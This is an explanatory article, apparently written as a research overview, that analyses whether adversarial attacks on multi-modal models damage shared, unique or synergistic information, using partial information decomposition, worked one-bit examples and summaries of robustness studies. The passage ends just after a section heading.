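# Do adversarial attacks on multi-modal models damage shared or complementary information?

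## What the question asks

A multi-modal model is a machine-learning model that works with more than one type of input, or *modality*, such as images and sound or images and text. Like other neural networks, these models are vulnerable to adversarial attacks. An attacker can make the model give a wrong answer by altering an input in a carefully chosen way that is too slight for a person to notice.

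The inputs to a multi-modal model usually overlap. In a clip of someone chopping wood, the picture shows an axe and the soundtrack has its thud, and either may be enough to name the action. This overlapping information is *shared*. *Complementary* information is what one input adds to the other, either because only that input carries it or because it emerges only from the two together. The question is which of these a successful attack damages. This matters in practice because a clean second input can in principle replace shared information that an attacker has spoiled in the first, but not information that only the first could supply.

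### Two kinds of multi-modal model

The survey *Multimodal Machine Learning* (Baltrušaitis, Ahuja and Morency, 2017) divides multi-modal representations into two types, joint and coordinated. A joint design merges the modalities into a single representation. A coordinated design keeps a separate representation for each modality and links them with a constraint, such as requiring matching inputs to have similar representations.

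A fusion model follows the joint design, combining features from several modalities into one prediction. Tian and Xu (2021), in *Can audio-visual integration strengthen robustness under multimodal attacks?*, built a simple example that classifies the event in a short video clip. One network turns the sound wave into a list of numbers, called a feature vector, and another does the same for a video frame. The model joins the two vectors end to end, and a final layer converts the result into a probability for each class. One of their datasets, Kinetics-Sounds, consists of ten-second YouTube clips of 27 human activities such as ripping paper, tap dancing and singing. On clean clips, the fusion model classified 72.4% correctly, against 66.1% for a model with only the picture and 36.0% for a model with only the sound. The soundtrack was quite informative by itself but added only about six points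 to the picture's accuracy, which suggests that the picture already held much of the soundtrack's useful information. Accuracy figures don't show how much, because a model may fail to use information in its inputs.

The standard example of the coordinated design is CLIP, an image-and-text model from *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). It has two encoders, one for images and one for text, and both produce vectors in a common embedding space, where an image should lie close to its own caption. CLIP was trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the web. *Dependency, Compression, and Synergy* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that a batch of N pairs yields N correct pairings and N² − N incorrect ones, and that training raises the similarity of the correct pairings relative to the rest. *MultiCapCLIP* (2023) notes that the resulting space measures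 image-text similarity well enough to allow classification with an open vocabulary. To classify an image, a user writes a short caption for every class and picks the one whose vector lies nearest to the image's.

Tian and Xu trained their model on labels, so its inputs can be informative about a definite answer. CLIP's training instead used only matched pairs of pictures and texts, with no labels.

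### Adversarial perturbations and their limits

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes adversarial examples as inputs with "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations". "Small" usually means that no single number in the input, such as a pixel value in an image, changes by more than a set limit, written ε. In the paper's best-known demonstration, ε was 0.007, the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record.

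Their fast gradient sign method finds a perturbation η in one step:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the input, y the right answer, θ the model's parameters, and J the loss, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from y. The gradient ∇ₓ J gives the direction in which changing each pixel would raise the loss. The method keeps only the sign of each gradient entry and moves every pixel by ε in that direction.

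Such tiny changes work because they add up. Suppose part of the model computes a weighted sum of n input values, with weights of average magnitude m. A perturbation that changes every input by the maximum ε, in the direction of its weight's sign, shifts the sum by εmn. The cap ε stays fixed, but n can be a hundred thousand or more in an ordinary photograph. Random noise of the same size has far less effect because its contributions cancel on average, so the direction of the change matters far more than its size. The model can also be confident in the resulting wrong answers. With ε = 0.25 on images of handwritten digits, whose pixels range from 0 to 1, Goodfellow and colleagues made one network misclassify 89.4% of the images at an average confidence of 97.6%.

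A single step is a crude way to search for a perturbation. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) notes that the fast gradient method was designed for speed, not to find the best possible perturbation, and describes a refinement that takes many smaller steps and clips the total change to at most ε. Projected gradient descent (PGD) applies this principle by computing the gradient, taking a small step, projecting the result back into the permitted range, and repeating from the new point. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) lists PGD as the typical method when the attacker has access to the model's gradients. The attacker can also aim for a particular wrong answer by lowering the loss for that answer instead of raising the loss for the right one.

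With two modalities there are two perturbations, δ1 and δ2, each with its own cap. The attacker looks for the pair that does the most harm:

maximise J(θ, x1 + δ1, x2 + δ2, y), with δ1 within ε1 and δ2 within ε2

An attack is single-modality if one cap is zero, so the model receives that input clean, and joint if both caps are above zero. Pixels and sound samples have no common scale, so equal caps do not mean equally noticeable changes.

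An attack that perturbs only one modality may still exploit the way the model combines modalities. When Tian and Xu perturb only the sound, they compute the gradient of the whole model's loss with respect to the sound, with the clean picture as the other input. The perturbation is therefore tailored to that particular picture and to the way the model combines it with sound.

### Information in bits

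To say what an attack damages, we first need to measure the information the inputs provided, and information theory gives us a way to do this. An outcome with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits, so rarer outcomes are more surprising. The *entropy* H(Y) of a label Y is its average surprise, which measures how uncertain we are about the label before seeing any input. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit. A label with 27 equally common values, like an idealised version of the activities in Kinetics-Sounds, has an entropy of 4.75 bits.

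*Mutual information* is the average amount by which an input X reduces that uncertainty:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

where H(Y|X) is the entropy that remains once X is known. A soundtrack that always narrowed the 27 activities down to three equally likely ones would leave 1.58 bits of uncertainty, and would thus provide 3.17 bits. The *conditional* mutual information I(X1;Y|X2) is the further reduction that modality 1 brings to someone who already has modality 2.

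These are averages over a whole dataset, and individual examples can differ widely. Some clips can be understood from the picture alone, while others make sense only with both inputs. *Information-Theoretic Decomposition for Multimodal Interaction Learning* (Yang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) centres its analysis on this variation.

### Dividing the total into four parts

Mutual information gives the total that two modalities provide about a label, I(X1,X2;Y), and the amount that each provides alone. It does not tell whether the two amounts overlap. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, proposed the scheme that now goes by the name of partial information decomposition, or PID. It splits the total into four parts, none of them negative:

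- R, the *redundancy* or shared information: what each modality provides about the label by itself
- U1, the *unique information* of modality 1: what modality 1 provides about the label and modality 2 does not
- U2, the unique information of modality 2
- S, the *synergy*: what appears only when the modalities are read together

Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying & Modeling Multimodal Interactions*, brought the scheme into multi-modal machine learning, with ways to estimate the four parts on large datasets. The parts satisfy three equations:

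I(X1,X2;Y) = R + U1 + U2 + S

I(X1;Y) = R + U1

I(X2;Y) = R + U2

Conditional mutual information follows by subtraction. What modality 1 adds to modality 2 is the total minus what modality 2 provides alone:

I(X1;Y|X2) = I(X1,X2;Y) − I(X2;Y) = (R + U1 + U2 + S) − (R + U2) = U1 + S

Three equations cannot determine four unknowns, so calculating the parts requires a separate definition of one of them, usually redundancy. Researchers have proposed several definitions, which do not always agree. Williams and Beer calculate redundancy by taking the smaller of the amounts of information that the two sources provide about each label, then averaging over the labels.

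Before PID, researchers commonly measured overlap with a single number, I(X1;Y) − I(X1;Y|X2). In terms of the four parts, this is (R + U1) − (U1 + S), or R − S. It is positive when redundancy exceeds synergy and negative when synergy exceeds redundancy. It is zero when both are absent, but also when they are present in equal amounts. For example, suppose a label consists of two independent bits, one that both modalities copy and one that can be recovered only by combining them. Then R = 1 and S = 1, so the measure is zero even though the modalities share a bit. It would still be zero after an attack that destroyed both bits.

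### Three one-bit tasks

Three small tasks that Williams and Beer use as illustrations isolate the parts. In each task, the label is a fair coin flip, so there is exactly one bit to learn.

In the copying task, both modalities equal the label. Each alone provides one bit about the label, and so does the pair. Modality 1 adds no information once modality 2 is known, so U1 + S = 0, and by symmetry U2 + S = 0. Since no part can be negative, U1, U2 and S are all zero and R = 1. A photograph of a dog with the caption "a dog" comes close to this case.

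In the second task, modality 1 equals the label and modality 2 is a constant, such as the signal from a failed microphone. Modality 2 provides no information about the label, so R + U2 = 0 and both terms are zero. Modality 1 provides one bit, so U1 = 1, which equals the total.

In the exclusive-or task, each modality is an independent random bit, and the label is 1 when the two bits differ and 0 when they agree. Either bit alone gives no information about the label, so R, U1 and U2 are all zero, but both together determine it, so S = 1. Sarcasm is a rough everyday counterpart. Yang and colleagues mention a positive facial expression with a negative tone of voice, where the mismatch is the clue. The comparison is only rough because a negative tone by itself is already some evidence of sarcasm.

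| Task | I(X1;Y) | I(X2;Y) | I(X1,X2;Y) | R | U1 | U2 | S | U1 + S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both modalities copy the label | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only modality 1 has the label | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Label is the exclusive-or | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In these tasks, the equations and the ban on negative parts determine every value under any definition of redundancy. Most tasks are mixtures, and the values of their parts depend on the definition. Williams and Beer give the example of a label with three equally likely values, 0, 1 and 2, where modality 1 reveals only whether the label is 2, and modality 2 reveals only whether it is 1. The total is 1.58 bits. Their definition divides it into 0.58 bits of redundancy and a third of a bit each for U1, U2 and S, and other definitions divide it differently. But U1 + S is two thirds of a bit under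 every definition, because it equals I(X1;Y|X2), which can be calculated without PID.

### What "complementary" and "shared" can mean

Writers use "complementary" for at least three different quantities. In multi-view learning, an older field that studies several descriptions of the same objects, it tends to mean unique information. *polyview* (2026), which presents a software package for that field, refers to "unique (complementary) view contributions". *Federated Multi-View Learning for Private Medical Data Integration and Analysis* (2021) similarly explains the field's "complementary principle" as the idea that each view may contain information that the other views lack. Liang, Cheng and colleagues take their definition of the four parts from *Quantifying unique information* (Bertschinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2013), but that paper reserves the word for S, in the phrase "synergistic or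 complementary information".

In the third usage, complementary information is the sum of the two. *What Makes for Robust Multi-Modal Models in the Face of Missing Modalities?* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) defines the complementary information of a modality as its conditional mutual information with the label given the other modality, which is U1 + S for modality 1. For classification, it proves upper and lower bounds on the lowest error that any predictor can reach when one modality is missing. Both bounds rise with the complementary information of the missing modality, and they equal the bounds for complete inputs when that information is zero.

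Confusingly, *Factorized Contrastive Learning* (Liang, Deng and colleagues, 2023) calls the same conditional quantity "unique". It also uses S for shared information, defined as the older overlap measure, which is R − S in PID notation. For the exclusive-or task, its formulas give one bit of unique information in each modality and minus one bit of shared information. These values add up to the correct total but are hard to interpret separately.

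These differences can reverse a conclusion, so a claim that attacks damage complementary information means little unless it specifies a definition. The exclusive-or task has one bit of complementary information as Li and colleagues and Bertschinger and colleagues define it, but none as *polyview* defines it. For the task in which only modality 1 has the label, Bertschinger and colleagues would count none, while Li and colleagues and *polyview* would count one bit.

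From here on, complementary information means what a modality adds once the other is known, which is U1 + S for modality 1 and U2 + S for modality 2. This definition is useful because it doesn't depend on how redundancy is defined. However, both sums include synergy (S), so adding them to R counts S twice. The separate terms are necessary where the difference between unique information and synergy matters.

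"Shared" is ambiguous in a different way. In PID, shared information is always information *about* the label, Y. Much work on aligning modalities leaves Y out, so information can count as shared whether or not a task needs it. *Aligning Multimodal Representations through an Information Bottleneck* (2025) divides each input into an "essence", everything that both modalities contain, and "nuisances", everything that only one of them contains. *Multimodal Semantic Communication using Shared and Unique Representation Decomposition* (2026) also treats whatever the two modalities have in common as shared. Its example of unique information is tone of voice, which is in a recording but not in a transcript.

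Liang and colleagues' *Factorized Contrastive Learning* separates the information two modalities share into a part that is relevant to the task and a part that is not. Suppose a photograph and its caption both show that a dog is on a beach, and the task is to name the breed. The beach is shared information, but it doesn't help identify the breed. An attack could erase every trace of the beach from the photograph without changing R.

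Conversely, R can be above zero even when the modalities share no content. Suppose the label is 1 only when two independent random bits are both 1. Knowing one bit gives no hint about the other. Yet each bit by itself provides 0.31 bits of information about the label, and in the same way, since a 0 in either one rules out the label 1. Under the definitions of both Williams and Beer and Bertschinger and colleagues, all of that information is redundant.

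For this reason, *shared information* will mean R, which is defined relative to a label, and *shared content* will mean whatever two modalities have in common, whether or not it is relevant to the label. CLIP's training objective concerns shared content. Calling an embedding space or encoder "shared" only means that several modalities or applications use it, whatever information passes through it.

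Research on audio-visual speech recognition shows why the distinction between shared and complementary information matters for robustness. Baltrušaitis and colleagues recount that early researchers hoped seeing the speaker's lips would improve recognition in all conditions, but it helped mainly when the sound was noisy. They conclude that the two modalities captured the same information, which made the system more robust to noise without improving it on clean speech. This finding doesn't show whether redundancy also protects against an attacker, who chooses the perturbation with access to the whole model.

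### Four candidate answers

Four explanations of a successful attack are in play:

- **Loss of complementary information.** The perturbation destroys what the attacked modality adds to the other, and the clean modality cannot replace it.
- **Shared content as the target.** The perturbation separates an input from what it has in common with its partner, or ties it to the content of a wrong partner.
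- **Faulty weighing.** The clean modality still has enough information for the right answer, but the model gives too much weight to the attacked one.
- **Broken interaction.** The step that reads the modalities together stops working as it should, even where each modality taken alone remains usable.

The idea that attacks target shared content fits models like CLIP most naturally. *GapAttack* (2026) describes a family of attacks that perturb an input until its vector in the common embedding space is as close as possible, by cosine similarity, to a target the attacker chooses. The ideas of faulty weighing and broken interaction fit models with a fusion step. Jain and colleagues mention both when they write that attacks on fusion can make a model "misinterpret or improperly weigh multimodal inputs".

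The four explanations are compatible, but they do not all refer to the same thing. Loss of complementary information is a claim about U1 + S, and testing it requires a label. An attack on shared content may reduce R, depending on whether that content matters for the task. Faulty weighing is a claim about how the model uses its inputs, and it could be true even if the clean modality alone were enough for a correct answer. No published study appears to have measured R, U1, U2 and S in the same model before and after an attack, so the case for any of these explanations has to rest on derivation and indirect measurements.

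## Deciding what counts as damage

A multi-modal model turns its inputs into features and then into a decision. An attack can harm one stage and leave another untouched, so a claim that it damages information is incomplete unless the stage is specified.

### Input, features and decision

Damage at the input is a drop in the mutual information between the perturbed signals and the label, I(X1 + δ1, X2 + δ2; Y). This quantity measures how much an ideal observer, with unlimited computing power and exact knowledge of how the attacker behaves, could learn about the label from the signals. It depends on the model only if the attacker used the model to choose the perturbations.

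The encoders then compute features. By the data processing inequality, this step can lose information about the label but cannot add any. *Exploring Adversarial Examples and Adversarial Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) estimates the mutual information between a middle layer's output and the label over the course of training, for ordinary image classifiers and for classifiers trained on adversarial examples. The trends are nearly the same for both kinds of network, on both original and adversarial inputs. Since adversarial training makes a network harder to fool, this mutual information seems to miss much of what makes a network robust.

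The model's output is a single signal, so it can't be divided into R, U1, U2 and S, which require two sources. *Securing Multimodal AI through Internal Information Decomposition* (2026) works around this by comparing the predictions a model makes from each modality alone with its prediction from both. Its "redundancy" is the agreement between the single-modality predictions, and its "synergy" is the drop in entropy from their average to the combined prediction. Both are named after parts of the PID, but neither takes the right answer into account, and the synergy can be negative. Because the redundancy measures agreement regardless of correctness, it can be high both for harmless inputs and for attacks in which the modalities cooperate, as the paper notes.

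### Random flips in the one-bit tasks

The three one-bit tasks show what happens at the input. Suppose that modality 1 flips at random with probability 0.1 and modality 2 stays clean. Anyone who sees the resulting bit can be 90% sure of the original, which leaves an uncertainty of

0.1 · log₂(1/0.1) + 0.9 · log₂(1/0.9) = 0.469 bits

The perturbed bit therefore provides 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits about the original.

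| Task | Total | R | U1 | U2 | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both modalities copy the label | 1 → 1 | 1 → 0.531 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0.469 | 0 → 0 |
| Only modality 1 has the label | 1 → 0.531 | 0 → 0 | 1 → 0.531 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Label is the exclusive-or | 1 → 0.531 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 1 → 0.531 |

When only modality 1 contains the label, flips in that modality reduce unique information. In the exclusive-or task, a flip in modality 1 reverses the answer given by the pair, so synergy falls by the same 0.469 bits.

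In the copying task, by contrast, modality 2 still equals the label, so the total stays at one bit. Modality 1 still adds nothing to modality 2, so U1 and S stay at zero. Modality 1 alone now provides 0.531 bits, so R + U1 = 0.531 and R = 0.531. Modality 2 alone still provides one bit, so R + U2 = 1 and U2 = 0.469. Both modalities used to carry these 0.469 bits, and now only modality 2 does. As with the clean tasks, these values hold under any definition of redundancy.

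### Why the net loss is complementary

The chain rule of mutual information, which is the earlier formula for I(X1;Y|X2) rearranged, explains the pattern:

I(X1,X2;Y) = I(X2;Y) + I(X1;Y|X2)

An attack on modality 1 changes neither modality 2 nor the label, so I(X2;Y) stays the same. Any change in the total information about the label must therefore be a change in I(X1;Y|X2), which is U1 + S, the complementary information of modality 1. The attack can remove at most the information that modality 1 added to modality 2. In the copying task, modality 1 added none, so the attack could not reduce the total.

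Shared information can still shrink. But I(X2;Y) = R + U2 is fixed, so every bit lost from R is added to U2. The net loss at the input from a single-modality attack is therefore always complementary, even when the attack removes all the redundancy.

This is true by definition and is not a finding about attacks. Complementary information is what the other modality cannot supply, so any loss that the clean modality cannot make up is complementary. The result also depends on which modality's complementary information is measured. In the copying task, modality 2's complementary information rises from 0 to 0.469 bits because modality 2 has become the only reliable source. A study that measured only U2 + S would report that the attack had increased complementary information.

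### Attacks on both modalities

The argument fails for joint attacks, because I(X2;Y) is no longer fixed. Suppose an attacker in the copying task flips both modalities, each independently with probability 0.1. Each modality alone now provides 0.531 bits about Y. The pair provides 0.742 bits, since two modalities that agree are very likely to be right, while two that disagree provide no information about Y. The total has fallen by 0.258 bits, but I(X1;Y|X2) has risen from 0 to 0.211 bits, because X1 now helps correct for errors in X2. Shared information, R, can be no more than 0.531 bits, so it has fallen by at least 0.469 bits, and new synergy or unique information has offset part of that loss.

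An attacker who flips both bits on the same 10% of examples does more harm. The modalities then always agree, so comparing them can't reveal an error. The total information falls to 0.531 bits, and all of the loss is in R.

An attacker who perturbs only one modality per example can still destroy all the information if the choice of modality is unpredictable. Suppose a coin toss decides which of the two copies to flip in each example. The modalities then always disagree. Each is right half the time, and the observer can't tell which one is right, so the total information is zero. If the observer knew the result of each coin toss, the full bit would still be available. The chain-rule result therefore applies only when the attacked modality is the same throughout the dataset and the observer knows which one it is.

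The coin-toss attack shows that a second copy of the label helps only someone who can tell which copy to trust. This qualifies the common view, given in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026), that "redundant information provides robustness" because several signals contain it.

### Wrong answers without lost information

Now suppose that an attacker flips modality 1 every time instead of at random. None of the three tasks loses any information, because the ideal observer can recover the original bit by inverting the flipped one. All the parts keep their original values.

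A trained model can't adjust to the attack, because its parameters are already fixed. In the task where only modality 1 has the label, a decoder that repeats modality 1 is always right before the attack and always wrong after it.

The same can happen in the copying task, where an intact copy of the label is still available. Take a decoder that computes

0.7 · x1 + 0.3 · x2

and answers 1 if the result is above 0.5. On clean inputs it is always right. When the label is 1 and modality 1 is flipped, the sum is 0.3 and the decoder answers 0. When the label is 0, the sum is 0.7 and it answers 1. Its accuracy has dropped from 100% to 0%, while R is still one bit and complementary information is still zero. With the weights exchanged, the decoder would have made no errors at all. This is faulty weighing in its purest form.

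Yang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying and Enhancing Multi-modal Robustness with Modality Preference*, analyse the real counterpart of this decoder, a model that encodes each modality separately and adds up their weighted contributions. They prove that a perturbation of modality 1 cannot change the model's answer from the right class to its closest rival if its size is below

(c1ζ1 + c2ζ2 + β) / (c1τ1)

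Here ζ1 and ζ2 are the margins by which each modality alone favours the right class, c1 and c2 are the weights of those margins in the decision, and β is a constant. τ1 limits how fast ζ1 can change as the input changes. The numerator is the model's lead on the clean example, and the denominator is the fastest rate at which an attack on modality 1 can reduce that lead. The formula contains no measure of R, U1, U2 or S, so two models with the same training data and the same available information can differ widely in robustness. The paper adds that training often makes a model rely on whichever modality is easier to learn from, regardless of how easy that modality is to perturb.

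### Usable information

Mutual information is a poor measure of damage to a model because it reflects what an ideal observer could recover, and such an observer can undo almost any attack. The measure is even less suitable for the small perturbations that usually count as adversarial. A person still recognises the attacked image, so the evidence for the right answer is still there and is lost only to a particular kind of decoder, such as the attacked model.

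Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a quantity that depends on the decoder. They first choose a class V of permitted decoders, each of which turns an input into a probability for every label. The remaining uncertainty H_V(Y|X) is the average surprise at the right label under the best decoder in the class. Usable information is the reduction in uncertainty that the input allows:

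I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

where H_V(Y) is the average surprise when the best decoder has no input. If V contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information. The definition also requires that a decoder may always ignore its input, which guarantees that usable information is never negative.

Their main example is encryption. An encrypted message has the same mutual information with any label as the plain text, since unlimited computation could decrypt it, but a language model can use almost none of that information. Decryption makes it usable, so usable information can violate the data processing inequality. An adversarial perturbation can act like partial encryption, hiding information from the model without removing it from the input, so a preprocessing step may be able to restore what the model needs.

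The conditional form works in the same way. *Conditional probing* (2021) measures how much better a decoder performs with a baseline and an extra signal than with the baseline alone. With modality 2 as the baseline and modality 1 as the extra signal, this gain is the usable counterpart of I(X1;Y|X2). The chain-rule result still holds under this measure if the researcher refits the best decoder after the attack. A refitted decoder can get as much from modality 2 alone as before, so the entire change in the total is a change in what modality 1 adds.

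The usable information returns to one bit only if the decoder is refitted on enough examples of the always-flipped bit to learn to reverse it. A deployed model is not refitted on attacked data. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021) point out in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* that usable information assumes the same distribution for fitting and testing. The performance of a clean-trained model on attacked data is therefore a different quantity and should have a different name.

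Their *pointwise* score measures it for a single example. The score is the log-probability that the model assigns to the right label with the input, minus the log-probability it assigns without the input. Unlike usable information, this score can be negative, which means that the model would have done better without the input. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026), which describes usable information as "observer-relative", interprets negative scores the same way.

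To see how far the two measures can diverge, suppose that in the task where only modality 1 has the label, a decoder always assigns probability 0.9 to the label that modality 1 indicates. Without any input, it would assign each label probability 0.5, which is a surprisal of one bit. Its average score is one bit minus its average surprisal for the correct label.

| Share of bits flipped | Information available after refitting | Average score of the fixed decoder |
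|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.848 |
| 0.1 | 0.531 | 0.531 |
| 0.3 | 0.119 | −0.103 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.737 |
| 1 | 1 | −2.322 |

The two columns agree at a flip rate of 0.1, where a confidence of 0.9 is exactly right. At 0.3 the input still contains a little information, but the fixed decoder would do better without the input. At 1 the input is fully informative, but the decoder does worst.

A score of zero is a natural boundary between lost information and false evidence. If an input has merely become uninformative, the score falls to zero, provided the decoder responds sensibly. A score below zero means that the input is misleading the decoder. When the decoder also has a clean second modality, the boundary is the score that modality achieves alone. Some clean examples also fall below the boundary. Ethayarajh and colleagues report a score of −4.6 bits for the sentence "Wash you!", which a grammar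 benchmark labels as ungrammatical. A negative score is therefore evidence of an attack's effect only when compared with the score for the same example before the attack.

### Attacks that add label information

An attacker can even increase the information in the input about the label. Suppose modality 1 is a random bit independent of the label. To mislead a decoder that relies on this bit, an attacker who knows the label always sets the bit to the label's opposite. This raises the information the bit provides about the label from zero to one full bit.

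Common attacks use the true label. It appears as y in the formula for the fast gradient sign method, so the perturbation can carry traces of it. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, found that a network can learn to use these traces. They trained a classifier on clean photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, and on photographs perturbed with this method. The classifier was right on 76.6% of clean test images but on 86.2% to 88.7% of attacked ones, depending on the size of the perturbation. They call this effect *label leaking* and attribute it to the simple, predictable change that a one-step method makes. The effect disappeared when they used attacks that did not need the true label. It also disappeared with many-step attacks, presumably because their perturbations are more varied.

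*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports the same rise in accuracy even when the attack does not use the true labels, and attributes it to adversarial training itself. In a network trained on one-step attacks, a step meant to raise the loss can lower it instead. Higher accuracy on attacked inputs therefore does not by itself prove that the label has leaked.

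If an attacker computes the perturbation using only the two inputs and perhaps a randomly drawn target class, the data processing inequality implies that the perturbed pair cannot have more information about the label than the clean pair. Information can still move between modalities. A perturbation of the sound that depends on the picture may add some of the picture's information to the sound. This increases the information about the label in the sound alone, but not the total. Only an attacker who uses the true label can leak information about it into the inputs and raise the total. Kurakin and colleagues recommend using the model's predicted label instead. The model computes that label from the inputs, so the limit still applies.

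Measuring usable information reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. A weak class of decoders will not detect faint traces of the label, but the ImageNet classifier, an ordinary neural network, detected them easily. A researcher who refits decoders on attacked data could therefore mistake leaked labels for evidence that survived the attack.

### Evidence that attacks mislead

Flipped bits are an extreme case, but perturbations of real images also seem to supply false evidence. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) tested this directly. They perturbed images from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten classes, until a standard classifier assigned each one to a chosen target class, then relabelled each image as its target. To a person, the new training set looked mislabelled throughout, with dogs marked as cats, for example.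 They trained a new classifier on this set and tested it on clean, correctly labelled images.

With targets chosen at random, the new classifier was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 95.3% for one trained on the original data and 10% for guessing. It must have learned something real about cats from the perturbations that caused other animals to be classified as cats. When each class had a fixed target, so that its visible content was consistently paired with the same wrong label, the new classifier still reached 43.7%. The perturbations had evidently added patterns that are typical of the target class in ordinary images, not just erased those of the original class. Ilyas and colleagues call such patterns useful but non-robust because they predict the label well in normal data, but an attacker can reverse their correlation with it.

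Their two ways of choosing a target match the two kinds of flip. With a random target, the non-robust patterns mislead and no longer carry information about the original class. With a fixed target for each class, they mislead just as much, but anyone who knew the rule could work back from the target to the original class. The experiment does not cover every attack. The paper cites work in which Nakkiran constructs adversarial examples that cannot be used to train a useful classifier.

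Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, show how a single perturbation can erase and mislead at once. They built an artificial task in which each input number is evidence for one class, and the label is the class with the largest sum. A small network has to represent all the classes in a layer with fewer dimensions than there are classes, so their representations overlap. This overlap lets a perturbation strengthen the target class and weaken the original one at the same time. The attacks that PGD found closely matched the best attack calculated from the network's weights, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. An attack counted as successful only if the true class, recomputed from the perturbed numbers, had not changed. In every successful attack, adding up the input would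 therefore still have given the right answer, so the damage was all in the network.

In a real model it is harder to separate lost evidence from false evidence. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Mutual Information Estimation* (2022) proposes measuring the mutual information between the output and the natural input, and between the output and the adversarial noise. A fall in the first would indicate lost evidence, and a rise in the second would indicate that the noise is influencing the output. This separation assumes that little information is common to the natural input, the noise and the output, which is questionable because attackers compute the noise from the input.

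### Missing modalities and attacked ones

The clearest theoretical case for complementary information as the key to robustness comes from the bounds that Li and colleagues prove for missing inputs. The bounds concern the *Bayes error*, the lowest error rate that any predictor can reach. Let Γ1 stand for the complementary information of modality 1, I(X1;Y|X2). For a label with K classes and complete inputs, the Bayes error P lies within these limits, with entropies in natural logarithms:

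(H(Y|X1,X2) − log 2) / log K ≤ P ≤ 1 − exp(−H(Y|X1,X2))

Without modality 1, the remaining uncertainty is H(Y|X2). By the chain rule this equals H(Y|X1,X2) + Γ1, so the limits become

(H(Y|X1,X2) + Γ1 − log 2) / log K ≤ P_missing ≤ 1 − exp(−H(Y|X1,X2) − Γ1)

For a numerical label between −1 and 1, they prove that the lowest possible mean squared error rises by at most Γ1/2.

These limits are loose. Suppose there are 27 classes, the complete inputs determine the label, and modality 1 has two bits of complementary information. The best error rate without modality 1 could then be anywhere from 21% to 75%. With only two classes, the lower limit is never above zero, so it excludes nothing. When Γ1 = 0, however, the result is exact. Modality 1 then never changes the label probabilities once modality 2 is known, so the best predictor loses nothing without it.

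Li and colleagues conclude that the amount of complementary information determines how far performance falls when a modality is missing. To make full use of the remaining modality, they recommend that each encoder capture all the label information in its own input, including the shared part. If only one encoder has learned the shared information, the model loses it when that encoder's input is missing, even though the other input still contains it. They accept that some tasks need both modalities, and that no training method can prevent a drop in performance on those tasks.

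Their experiments support the advice better than they support the general conclusion. They simulate a missing modality by replacing its data with zeros, without giving the model any indication that it is missing. One dataset, AV-MNIST, pairs degraded images of handwritten digits with noisy recordings of spoken digits. Their adapted model starts from encoders trained separately on each modality, then trains on examples in which one modality is sometimes missing. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

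| Dataset and missing input | Model with only the other input | Plain fusion, complete | Plain fusion, input missing | Adapted fusion, input missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AV-MNIST, sound | 97.29 | 99.10 | 17.10 | 97.21 |
| AV-MNIST, image | 95.84 | 99.10 | 66.75 | 95.24 |
| Kinetics-Sounds, sound | 62.78 | 69.25 | 57.52 | 62.88 |
| Kinetics-Sounds, picture | 26.76 | 69.25 | 17.08 | 27.34 |

On AV-MNIST, images alone are enough for 97.29% accuracy, so the best predictor could lose only a little without sound. The plain fusion model and the adapted model used the same data, and so had the same complementary information, but the first lost 82 points and the second fewer than three. The theorem limits what the best predictor must lose, and we can infer little from it about what an ordinary model will lose.

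The choice of replacement also matters. In the copying task, a decoder with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 is still always right if a neutral 0.5 replaces modality 1. If a constant 0 replaces it, the decoder always answers 0 and is right only half the time. Neither constant carries any information about the label, but the decoder treats a 0 as evidence for label 0. Some of the losses in the table may have a similar cause.

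The theorem's upper limit still holds for the best predictor when a modality is attacked rather than missing. A predictor that knows modality 1 is under attack can ignore it, so its error is never higher than if the modality were missing. But the lower limit no longer holds, because an attack may leave some of the complementary information in place.

For a fixed model, even the upper limit does not hold. An attacked modality, unlike a missing one, can provide strong evidence for a wrong answer, and a model without information about the attack will not discount that evidence. In the copying task with the neutral replacement, the decoder loses nothing when modality 1 is missing but gets every example wrong when an attacker flips it. Complementary information is zero in both cases, so it cannot determine the harm.

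In *EviBench*, Shan, Zhuo and colleagues (2026) test how models answer questions about products in sales livestreams, treating missing evidence and contradictory evidence as separate conditions. They create contradictions by openly editing the product text, not by small perturbations. Of the 1,962 examples with only missing evidence, 1,720 still have a supported answer. In all 426 examples with a contradiction, the correct response is to decline to answer.

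## Estimating shared and complementary information in a trained model

To find out what an attack damaged, a researcher needs values for R, U1, U2 and S before and after it. Estimates of the three mutual informations I(X1;Y), I(X2;Y) and I(X1,X2;Y) give only three equations for these four unknowns, so the researcher must also choose a definition of redundancy. That choice can determine whether the attack appears to have damaged shared or complementary information.

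### What the three mutual informations settle

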